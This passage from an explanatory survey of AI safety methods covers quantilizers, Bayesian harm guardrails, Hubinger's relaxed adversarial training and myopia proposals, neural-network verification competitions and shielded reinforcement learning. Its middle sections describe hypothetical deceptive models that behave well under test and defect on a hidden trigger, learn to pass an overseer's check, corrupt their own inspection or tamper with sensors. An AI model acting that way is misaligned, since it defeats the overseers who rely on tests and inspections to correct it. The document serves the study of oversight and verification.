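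Cutting the distribution down to its top tenth makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before, so its contribution to the expected harm grows at most tenfold. This holds for any harm, foreseen or not.

Suppose that estimated values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that one in 10,000 human-like actions would be disastrous:

| Rule | Average estimated value | Highest possible chance of disaster |
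|---|---|---|
| Follow the base distribution (q = 1) | 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| q = 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 1,000 |
| q = 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 100 |
| q = 0.0001 | 99.995 | Certain |

Almost all of the gain is reached by q = 0.1. Lowering q to 0.01 adds 4.5 points and multiplies the worst-case risk by ten. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on worst-case risk gets a higher estimated value. For instance, sampling ten actions and taking the best has the same tenfold limit as q = 0.1 but averages only about 91.

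A quantilizer has no rule for stopping. It chooses inaction only if the person might have done nothing and that option ranks high enough. It also never takes an action that the base distribution leaves out, however good. The guarantee limits risk to 1/q times that of the base distribution, so it depends on that distribution being as safe as the designer believes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that nobody has explained where a trusted distribution would come from. It adds that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly all at once.

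Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. Suppose a human trader has an independent 10% chance of selling heavily each day, and 30 such days in a row would crash the market. The trader has a 1 in 10^30 chance of causing that crash. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might sell heavily every day, because heavy selling could be the top tenth of the trader's actions on each day. Choosing among whole 30-day plans would restore the tenfold limit, but the agent could then depart much less from what the trader would do.

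Another objection is that a quantilizer might build an agent that maximises without limit. MIRI replies that this is unlikely if such delegation has very low probability under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* still argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it modifies itself or builds new agents.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also fails if the ranking can miss large benefits as well as large harms. Suppose half the base actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half a hidden harm of 1,000. For a person choosing among them, the hidden effects average to zero, but if the ranking places the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 causes a hidden harm of 1,000 every time. When hidden benefits and harms are both unbounded, only following the base distribution carries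 a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the agent's reward differed from the true goal. They beat an ordinary reward maximiser in all three. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than plain imitation of the human demonstrations at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at a driving task and video pinball. Pinball was the task with a theoretical guarantee, but that guarantee only sets a floor, and the trained networks only approximated a true quantilizer.

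### Bounding the probability of harm

A designer can also leave the agent's goals alone and block any action that might be too dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Relying on the average opinion can fail if that member is in the minority. It is safe to follow the most worried member instead, but then actions can be blocked because of theories with almost no support.

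Their guardrail listens only to theories that are plausible enough. A theory qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more probable theories. The guardrail blocks an action if any qualifying theory puts the chance of harm above a limit C. (Where to set C depends on the cost of the harm, which a later section takes up.)

Let C be 5% for the delivery robot. With α at 0.05, the collapse model's weight of 0.03 is too low to qualify. The highest chance of harm among the remaining models is 2%, so the guardrail allows the shortcut. With α at 0.02, the collapse model qualifies, and the guardrail blocks the shortcut because that model's 60% chance of harm exceeds C. The weighted average chance of harm over all three models is about 2%, so a guardrail based on the average would allow the shortcut.

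Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the initial weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100 million, so the guardrail must consider a great many improbable theories.

The experiment used a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. There were 1,024 possible theories about the payouts, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. The episode ended if the guardrail rejected every action. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected little and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as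 a guardrail that used the average, sometimes slightly better or worse.

The estimates were high enough more often than the theorem required, so the guarantee was looser than necessary. Raising α for this reason would still be risky, because guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion. They overestimated danger mainly for safer actions, where overestimating does less good.

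A limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk either. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent often died when the limit C was 10%, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

A low α can also help prevent sensor tampering. The theories "harm happened" and "the sensors recorded harm" make the same predictions while the sensors work, but an agent that follows only one of them might learn to disable the sensors. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories, so it can block tampering before the first attempt, provided that the "harm happened" theory counts tampering as harm.

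*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies a related guardrail to a system that only makes predictions. The guardrail withholds a prediction if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. The guardrail doesn't block a prediction just because the situation was already dangerous. A rise from 10% to 11% adds only 0.11 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.31, although both add about one percentage point of risk. If the threshold were 0, the system would withhold even predictions that left the risk unchanged.

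### Making the set of hypotheses large enough

Bengio and colleagues' bound no longer holds if the true theory has no initial weight. Every theory the guardrail consults may then predict that a deadly action is safe, and more data may not correct this. The usual remedy is to start with a very large set of theories. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every world-model that a computer program could approximate, so it is hard to see how the true one could be left out.

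But a larger set of theories also contains more in which harmless actions are disastrous, and it leaves less initial weight for the true one. Both safety theorems then require a more cautious setting. Data cannot remove all of this caution, because a theory that differs from the truth only about an action nobody has taken will fit the evidence as well as the truth does, however much is collected. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this over-caution as an open problem and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, which would help with the actions the mentor is willing to try.

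Nobody can do the full calculation over such a set, so a practical system would need an approximation. Developers can train several neural networks and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, as with the reward-model ensembles in a later section, but networks trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes. Early tests of a looser version of the idea have had mixed results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examined guardrails that predict the consequences of a language-model agent's actions. Relying more on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. Guardrails that used them to constrain the agent sometimes helped protect against harm, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and the agent could complete fewer tasks. The guardrails also made the agent much more expensive to run.

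## Theory: certifying a stricter property of a model's goals

The guardrails in the previous section judge one action or prediction at a time. A developer may also want assurance about the whole model, because a model can behave well in every test and still do something disastrous on an untested input. Some alignment researchers have proposed checking how the model chooses its outputs, looking for a property that is stricter than safety but easier to verify.

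### What tests can miss

Suppose a model behaves well in n independent tests and then handles m requests of the same kind. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is

m / (n + m + 1).

After a model passes a million tests without failing, the chance that it fails at least once is about 1% over the next 10,000 requests but about 50% over the next million. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) uses this kind of calculation to argue that testing can be enough if the model will be used far less than it was tested. Hubinger did this research at OpenAI, with guidance from Paul Christiano.

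The calculation assumes that the model cannot distinguish tests from real use. A deceptive model, in Hubinger's sense, behaves well during training so that training won't change its goals, and pursues those goals later. Christiano gave the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers cannot write that input, but if someone published the factors, the model could check them by multiplying them. A simpler trigger would be any date after training ended.

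Adversarial training is one way to look for rare failures. A person or program searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains the model on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) applied this to a filter meant to block story continuations in which someone gets injured, and gave the human searchers software to help them. The method still needs someone to produce each bad input, which is impossible in the RSA-2048 case.

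### Acceptable behaviour

Christiano proposed aiming for "acceptable" behaviour, a standard that has to meet two conditions:

- If a model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high average reward, its developers can be satisfied with it.
- Requiring acceptable behaviour at all times doesn't make a hard problem much harder.

Acceptable behaviour can still be poor. A coding model behaves acceptably if it writes a faulty function by mistake or writes nothing useful, but not if it plants a fault on purpose. Ordinary training is supposed to make the model useful, and the acceptability requirement only has to rule out the worst behaviour. Christiano's first condition is a form of soundness, and the second limits the loss caused by the gap.

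### Describing an input instead of producing it

Relaxed adversarial training makes the search easier by letting the adversary describe a class of inputs, which Christiano called a pseudo-input. In Hubinger's version:

1. The adversary proposes a description, such as "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048".
2. An overseer estimates the chance that an input of this kind will arise in real use.
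3. The overseer examines the model and estimates the chance that it would behave unacceptably on such an input.
4. Training penalises the model by the product of the two estimates, using the description that gives the highest product.

If the overseer put these chances at 2% and 30%, the penalty would be 0.6%. A developer who allowed a risk of at most 0.1% would reject the model, even though nobody had seen it misbehave.

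Christiano's original version restricted which descriptions the adversary could use. Without a restriction, the adversary could describe "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", and no model could behave well on those inputs. Hubinger's version allows such descriptions but weights them by probability, so this description adds little to the penalty if the overseer is confident that no such input will arise.

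This demands more of a model than the original test did. Suppose two models would give identical, harmless answers to every possible input, but the overseer can understand the internal workings of only one. Both would pass any behavioural test, but the model the overseer can't understand could fail relaxed adversarial training, because the overseer is uncertain by default and cannot rule out a hidden trigger. A model must therefore be acceptable, and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm that it is acceptable. Hubinger considers the most critical condition for success to be that such a model exists, is competitive and is not too hard to find.

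The overseer also needs to understand the model well enough to detect anything the model is capable of hiding. Hubinger suggests using a human assisted by the model itself, but a deceptive model could corrupt its own inspection. The human could instead work with an older version that developers already trust. If the overseer finds a problem, it can search the versions saved since that one for the point where the problem began, and developers can restart training from just before it. This works only if the model cannot learn to fool the older version between inspections.

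### Conditions on the property and the overseer

Hubinger later wrote down what a checkable property would have to satisfy. For a model M, let S(M) mean that M is not catastrophic (for example, that it isn't deceptive), A(M) that it has the stricter property, and O(M) that the overseer believes it has that property. There are two basic conditions:

- A(M) implies S(M), so every model with the stricter property is safe.
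- S(M) and O(M) together imply A(M), so the overseer's approval is correct whenever the model is safe.

The second condition requires nothing of the overseer when the model is unsafe, because a capable deceptive model might fool any inspection. Together the conditions leave five possible kinds of model:

| | Safe (S) | Has the stricter property (A) | Overseer approves (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
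| Safe, but the overseer is not convinced | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe, but lacks the stricter property | Yes | No | No |
| Unsafe and caught | No | No | No |
| Unsafe and not caught | No | No | Yes |

The last row means that approving a finished model does not by itself prove that the model is safe. Hubinger's guarantee depends on the whole course of training, which must start from a safe model and meet two other conditions. First, no single training step can turn a safe, approved model into an unsafe one. Second, whenever the model is safe but not approved, each training step must move it away from the unsafe models. If all of this holds, training never produces an unsafe model, by the same kind of induction used to verify programs.

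The gap is therefore useful in this scheme, because an overseer that rejects some safe models can notice a change for the worse while the model is still honest. A direct check for deception gives no such early warning, since the first model to fail it is already deceptive. Training that model to pass might only teach it to hide its deception better. Catching clumsy deception early in training could also give developers false confidence, because a more capable model might hide its deception from the start.

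Hubinger's last two conditions are that the best approved model must not perform much worse than the best safe model, and that the checks must not make training much harder. Hubinger notes that a wider buffer is safer but excludes more models. The number of excluded models doesn't determine the loss in performance, though. The buffer could exclude almost every safe model without any loss if the best approved model performed as well as the best excluded one.

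Hubinger doesn't prove that any property meets these requirements. The condition on single steps could be especially hard to guarantee, because a small change to a network's weights might change its behaviour abruptly. Hubinger also cites Rice's theorem as a reason not to check for deceptive behaviour directly, but the theorem would be an equal obstacle to checking A if A were a property of behaviour. A therefore has to concern the model's internal mechanism, which an overseer could in principle inspect without trying every input.

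### Myopia as a substitute for non-deception

Hubinger's main candidate for A is myopia, which means caring only about the present step. Suppose a model with a hidden goal can gain 1 by acting on it now, after which its developers notice and retrain it. If it behaves well for ten steps instead, they release it, and it can then gain 100. A far-sighted model would wait, but a myopic model compares only the 1 it gets now by acting with the 0 it gets now by waiting, so it acts on the goal immediately, where its developers can see it.

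In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger proposes first ensuring that a model is myopic and then using ordinary testing and retraining to correct its remaining faults. A myopic model can still have a bad goal, but tests of it are more informative because it has no reason to behave well now for the sake of a later reward.

Myopia also seemed easier to verify than non-deception. A deceptive model has a reason to hide its deception, but an overseer who checks for myopia throughout training could intervene before the model had such a reason. The overseer would examine what the model compares when it chooses an answer. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger describes a myopic model as one that judges its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to a human's answer, whereas a non-myopic model judges it by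 its consequences.

Ignoring later rewards is not enough to make the proxy sound. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), which Hubinger co-wrote, warns that a model that ignores them could still be deceptive in several ways. For instance, a model that accurately imitates a deceptive person will deceive. Myopia also doesn't rule out other harms. An agent that cares only about the next second could seize resources in the first half of that second to use in the second half. If Hubinger's fixed standard concerns only the output itself, it removes that incentive, but the developer must still choose a safe standard and prevent the model from creating other agents that plan ahead.

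The essay also distinguishes myopic training from myopic thinking. Rewarding a model only for its present answer doesn't guarantee that the model cares only about that answer. Myopic thinking is the property that matters, but the essay concedes that it was unclear precisely what this is, and an overseer cannot check for it without a definition.

### Whether a myopic model can do far-sighted work

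A myopic model might be unable to accept a worse result now for a better one later. For example, a myopic assistant scored on each reply would guess what the user meant whenever a guess scored higher than a clarifying question, even if asking would lead to a better final answer.

Hubinger replies that a myopic model can imitate a far-sighted process. One candidate is HCH, a hypothetical tree of people who answer questions by consulting one another. The tree could plan years ahead, while the model would care only about matching the tree's next answer. In training for this, a human consults the model, which learns to imitate the human's answers. Myopia might even help here, because a far-sighted model might give simpler, less useful help to make the human easier to predict.

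Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubted that this could work for the tasks that matter most. His example was designing a nanosystem, a molecular-scale machine whose effects unfold over hours and days. He argued that any system that reliably produces a working design must reason about those effects, even if each of its parts is short-sighted. Hubinger agreed that the model would reason about the distant future but denied that it would need to have goals about that future. Similarly, a program that predicts a chess grandmaster's next move may need to work out a 20-move plan, even though its only goal is to predict one move correctly.

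A commenter called dxu further argued that an imitation accurate enough to copy useful planning will also copy any deception the original process would engage in, while a less accurate one will probably lose the planning too. Hubinger replied that the developer should choose a process that wouldn't deceive. The developer cannot simply run that process instead of imitating it, because something like HCH would be far too slow. Hubinger also thought HCH was probably not capable enough and suggested more powerful targets, such as finding the hypothesis that best combines HCH's prior beliefs with the data.

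Yudkowsky expected accurate imitations to arrive years too late, and imperfect ones to become lethal when scaled up. Hubinger agreed that a model would be unsafe if it merely behaved like its target, and told the researcher Richard Ngo that training on imitation alone would probably not produce the right goal. The plan depends on an overseer confirming that the model's goal really is to imitate.

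Hubinger's distinction answers the claim that far-sighted work requires far-sighted goals, but it makes myopia harder to check. Useful models would also plan ahead, so an overseer cannot reject every model that does. The overseer has to distinguish a model that works out a long plan to predict someone's answer from one that works out the same plan to carry it out. This weakens one of the main reasons for choosing myopia, that it would be easy to verify.

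Hubinger and the commenters also disagreed about how much capability developers would give up. Joe Collman, another commenter, examined LCDT, a decision rule that Hubinger had cited as evidence that safe imitation is possible. The rule makes an agent assume that its choices cannot influence other agents. Collman thought this removed the incentive to deceive, but expected the resulting agent to reason too badly to be useful. Quintin Pope argued that even a modest loss of capability would stop most developers from adopting myopic training voluntarily. Hubinger answered that companies need aligned models for practical applications, so alignment is part of what they count as good results. None of them gave a measurement of the loss.

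### Models that learn to pass the check

Hubinger warns that a model trained to satisfy an overseer may overfit, becoming so hard to understand that it passes inspection without having the property. A comment on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adds that this could make bad behaviour harder to detect than if the developer had never trained on the check.

Hubinger answers that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, developers face ordinary overfitting, which Hubinger considers solvable, rather than a model that is trying to fool them. But this relies on the check never failing badly enough to let the model become deceptive. If the model does become deceptive, the same training may help it hide that.

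Developers could instead inspect the model periodically without training it on the results. This puts less optimization pressure on the check, but the model might already be deceptive by the next inspection. It might also never become transparent enough to pass, since nothing in its training encourages that.

### Progress towards a usable check

In 2021 Hubinger guessed that the hardest part of the plan would be building tools that could recognise a myopic model, even among models known not to be deceptive. More recent work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a related aim, but would replace the yes-or-no property A with a probability. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, describes a plan to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from a model's weights, without first having to observe such behaviour, and then to train the model until the estimate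 is acceptably low.

ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network on random inputs more efficiently than running the network on samples. But its accuracy is an average over many settings of the weights, and a trained model's weights are far from typical. The estimator would need extra information about the structure that training creates, and the ARC researcher says the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. ARC has also done little work on realistic inputs or on defining the behaviour that the model should be trained towards.

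Inspecting only the finished model may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, an overseer could not find a hidden trigger by studying them. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training, which is also when Hubinger's conditions would have to hold. Neither ARC's estimator nor Hubinger's proposal has yet produced a check that can certify a large language model as myopic or free of deception.

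## Computation: how much neural-network verifiers fail to certify

Researchers can measure the gap directly when the intended property has an exact definition, as robustness does for image classifiers, the neural networks that label pictures. A classifier is robust at a picture if no small change to the picture alters its label. "Small" usually means that each pixel value changes by at most a fixed amount, called the radius. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a radius of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two steps. People rarely notice such a change, but it can fool an ordinary network.

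A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network gives the right label to every permitted version of a picture. The intended property is that the network does so, and the checkable proxy is that the verifier proves this before its time runs out. The gap is the set of pictures where the network is robust but the verifier cannot prove it.

### Bracketing the true figure

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly under every permitted change. Computing this exactly usually takes too long, but researchers can place it between two numbers that they can measure:

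certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which a verifier finds a proof of robustness. It is a lower limit on the share that are robust, because the verifier may find no proof for some robust pictures. Accuracy under attack is the share for which a program searches for a permitted change that makes the network fail and finds none. Each change it finds is a real counterexample, but a failed search proves nothing, so this number is an upper limit. The share of pictures that are robust but uncertified is therefore at most the difference between the two. Better verifiers raise the lower limit, and better attacks reduce the upper one. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) note in *CTBENCH* that attackers who adapt to a defence have often defeated it, so an upper limit can be far too high.

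Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures. It proved that one network was robust on 66.04% of them and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version of the same network, the range was 60.28% to 74.61%. The wider network could therefore be the more robust of the two, despite its lower certified accuracy.

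### Intervals, linear bounds and search

Most of these networks are built from a simple operation called relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A very small network might compute

y = relu(x) + relu(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

Here y is the absolute value of x, so it is never more than 1. The interval method from abstract interpretation bounds each term between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 2 for y. It therefore cannot certify the true claim that y is at most 1.5. Splitting the input at 0 fixes this, because one of the two terms is always 0 in each half, and the upper bound for y drops to 1.

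Linear relaxations keep some of the connection between the terms. If the input z to a relu lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then relu(z) is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the straight line joining the two ends of the relu's graph. In the example, these lines give relu(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and the upper bound is exactly 1, so it doesn't need to split.

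Linear bounds can also be too loose. The network relu(x + 0.5) − relu(x) never exceeds 0.5, but at x = 0 the linear upper bound on the first term is 0.75, while the term's actual value is 0.5.

| Network, with x from −1 to 1 | True maximum | Linear bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| relu(x) + relu(−x) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| relu(x + 0.5) − relu(x) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Splitting at 0 and applying linear bounds to each half gives the correct 0.5. Branch and bound turns this kind of splitting into a general procedure:

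1. Bound the output over the whole set of permitted inputs, and stop if this proves the claim.
2. Otherwise, split the inputs into parts, or choose a relu whose input could be positive or negative and treat the two cases separately.
3. Bound each part, discard the parts where the claim is proved, look for counterexamples in the rest, and split again.

With unlimited time, branch and bound can settle every question about a relu network, so it is complete as well as sound. But every undecided relu can double the number of cases, and 30 of them could produce more than a billion. Verifying these networks is NP-hard, meaning that a method that was fast on every network could also be used to solve a large class of famously difficult problems quickly. For one set of test cases in the competition, Edoardo Manino turned logical formulas into networks, each of which has a counterexample exactly when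 some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. A verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly tell whether any such formula can be satisfied, which most computer scientists think no program can do.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, investigated how much of the gap better linear bounds could close. Most fast verifiers of the time relaxed each ReLU separately. Salman and colleagues showed that these methods all belonged to one family and computed the tightest bounds any member could achieve. They had to solve a separate optimisation problem for every neuron, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

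They compared these bounds with a faster method from the same family, an attack, and an exact solver limited to an hour per picture. The results below are for two networks that classify handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Pixels run from 0 to 1 and the radius is 0.1. They reported error rates, which are converted here to accuracy.

| | Trained against attacks | Trained using linear bounds |
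|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 96.67% | 95.91% |
| Accuracy under attack | 84.14% | 86.61% |
| True robust accuracy, from the exact solver | 65.63% to 83.75% | 85.55% |
| Certified by the tightest linear bounds | 38.41% | 82.76% |
| Certified by the faster method | 28.66% | 81.68% |

The exact solver finished every picture for the network trained using linear bounds, so the gap between the share of pictures that are robust and the share certified is known exactly. It is 2.8 percentage points with the tightest bounds and 3.9 with the faster method. For the network trained against attacks, the gap is between 27 and 45 percentage points even with the tightest bounds.

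The study also estimated the largest radius at which each network was robust. For digit classifiers trained normally or against attacks, the radius estimated using an attack was 1.5 to 5 times the radius that linear bounds could certify. This test used only ten pictures per dataset because the tightest bounds required so much computation.

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each layer in this way. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a tighter relaxation of individual neurons, and its fast algorithm outperformed the best possible result from the older methods. Branch and bound also overcomes the barrier, because each split tightens the relaxation.

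### Exact gaps in the 2026 competition

The main track of the 2026 competition contained 3,373 problems. In each, a verifier had to prove that a given network has a given property or find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108.

One entrant, SuperSimple, tries an attack and then linear bounds, and gives up if neither settles the question. On some sets of problems, other tools settled every case. The number of true properties is then known, and so is the number that SuperSimple's linear bounds failed to prove:

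| Type of network | True properties | Proved by SuperSimple | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 121 | 120 | 1% |
| Digit classifier, with slanted digits | 64 | 53 | 17% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 139 | 54 | 61% |
| Sentence classifiers | 418 | 161 | 61% |

The collision-avoidance networks have only 300 neurons and five inputs each, so even a small network can have a large gap. These percentages also depend on which properties the organisers of each set chose. For example, SuperSimple proved nothing on two sets of image classifiers, but the designers of those sets had deliberately left out every image that basic linear bounds could certify.

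Eight of the 13 tools in the competition also gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. The tool with the most incorrect answers gave 955, which its developer blamed on a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. An invalid counterexample is a false alarm, but a false proof would let an unsafe network pass, even if the verifier's method is sound in theory. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

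### Training networks to be easy to certify

Developers can narrow the gap by changing the network instead of the verifier. Adversarial training here means training the network on the altered pictures that an attack finds. Certified training calculates bounds on the network's output for all permitted changes, and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. The best recent methods combine the two approaches. Surprisingly, simple intervals usually work better in certified training than tighter bounds, partly because the penalty then changes more smoothly as the network learns.

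De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, used an adversarially trained network as a teacher, training a second network to imitate its internal features while also keeping the second network's bounds tight. Both had the seven-layer design that is standard in this field. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Training and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
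|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Certified, 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Certified, 8/255 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |

The certified accuracies of the adversarially trained networks were measured on only the first 500 test images because verifying those networks is slow. Mao and colleagues report that the same seven-layer design reaches 91.3% ordinary accuracy when trained without regard to robustness.

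Requiring a certificate does harm in two ways here. Some robust pictures still fail certification, which affects at most 6.2% of all test pictures at the smaller radius and 1.4% at the larger one. Certified training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, by about 7 points at the smaller radius and 23 at the larger one, compared with adversarial training. Counting only the verifier's failures would make the requirement seem less harmful at the larger radius, where it is actually much more harmful.

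The adversarially trained network also withstood the attack on more pictures at both radii. It may be the safer network, but a developer who insists on proof would have to reject it. The developer would instead get a network that performs worse on every test except certification but offers protection against attacks that nobody has found yet.

The loss of ordinary accuracy has been shrinking. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset with 200 classes, ordinary training reaches 48.0% accuracy. The best certified network in Mao and colleagues' 2025 comparison had an ordinary accuracy of 36.0% and a certified accuracy of 27.7% at a radius of 1/255. De Palma reached 43.9% and 27.6%, which reduced the loss from 12 points to about 4 with almost no change in certified accuracy.

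Published results in this field may be too favourable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images, results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. They also found that progress at larger radii had stalled, and that early methods were still competitive when properly tuned.

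Giving the verifier more time per image adds little to these comparisons. For one training method, cutting the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208 and did not change which trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy were best.

### The size of network within reach

The competition's networks ranged from about 100 adjustable numbers, or parameters, to 138 million. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest, the picture classifier VGG-16, although some allowed changes to only a single pixel. Two networks that sort pictures into 100 classes, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, give a better idea of current limits. α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 cases on these networks, with 100 seconds per picture. α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed these problems and removed the easiest ones.

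Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The competition used two small image-classifying transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, which their designers had simplified to make verification feasible. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so these problems would be unlikely to expose a false proof.

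Even a language model that developers consider small has billions of parameters, but size alone is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. At a radius of 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2% of pictures for De Palma's adversarially trained network and 64.4% for the certifiably trained network, which had the same design.

### Robustness as a stand-in for safety

Local robustness is itself a proxy for what people want from a classifier. A certificate covers only one image and changes to it within the chosen radius. A self-driving car's classifier could have high certified accuracy and still misread a stop sign that is tilted, badly lit or partly covered by a sticker. Local robustness can also be stricter than safety requires. A network that confuses two breeds of dog after a tiny change to the image fails the test, even if the car would brake for either breed.

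The substitution is easier to see with text, because a sentence has no pixels to adjust by small amounts. The competition's sentence classifiers handle medical questions to chatbots and questions from people asking whether they are talking to a robot. Their designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, turned each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the correct answer everywhere in the box.

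This box can leave out rephrasings that the designers didn't generate, so a proof doesn't cover every way of asking the question. It also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence. The best tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662. A counterexample can be any point in the box, so these results don't show how many of the 662 failures a user could cause by typing a sentence.

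## Experiments: agents confined to safe or low-impact actions

A robot or a game-playing program takes actions, whereas the classifiers in the previous section only label their inputs. One bad action can make a later accident unavoidable. Designers can restrict such an agent to actions that a program has checked, or penalise it for changing its environment too much. In a simulation, researchers can measure how many accidents this prevents and how much reward the agent loses.

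### Computing a shield

A shield is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions and leaves the rest of its behaviour to learning. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, and the shield's is to keep the water level within bounds:

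1. The designer writes a model that covers everything the tank might do.
2. A program marks the forbidden states, in which the tank is empty or full.
3. It also marks every state from which the agent could not be certain of avoiding a marked state, and repeats this until there is nothing left to mark.
4. In each unmarked state, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to lead to another unmarked state.

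Because of step 3, the shield acts well before an overflow. Once the valve opens, up to 6 litres could flow in before the agent can close it, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93.

The most permissive shield blocks an action only if the agent's safety could not be guaranteed afterward. Some shields give the agent a list of permitted actions, while others replace a bad action after the agent chooses it. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) explains that designers can derive both kinds from the same most permissive strategy.

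Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible given the model of the environment. A shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model, but the real environment may be a different one. If water flowed in at 1.5 litres per second and out at 0.5, the level would rise by only 3 litres in three seconds. Opening the valve at 96 litres would then be harmless, but the shield would still forbid it.

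### Worst-case assumptions and coarse models

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 m/s, it needs 25 m if it brakes at 8 m/s² and 50 m if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the designer doesn't know how much grip the road will have and assumes 4 m/s², the shield blocks driving at 20 m/s when an obstacle is less than 50 m ahead. If the car can actually brake at 8 m/s², the blocked cases between 25 and 50 m are false positives.

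The cautious assumption doubles the required distance but lowers the allowed speed by only 29%, from 20 m/s to 14.1 m/s with 25 m of clear road. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the designer assumed 8 m/s² but the car could brake at only 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s would still be moving at 14.1 m/s when it hit an obstacle 25 m away. A sensor that reliably measured grip would avoid both errors, because the shield could then use the right deceleration for each road.

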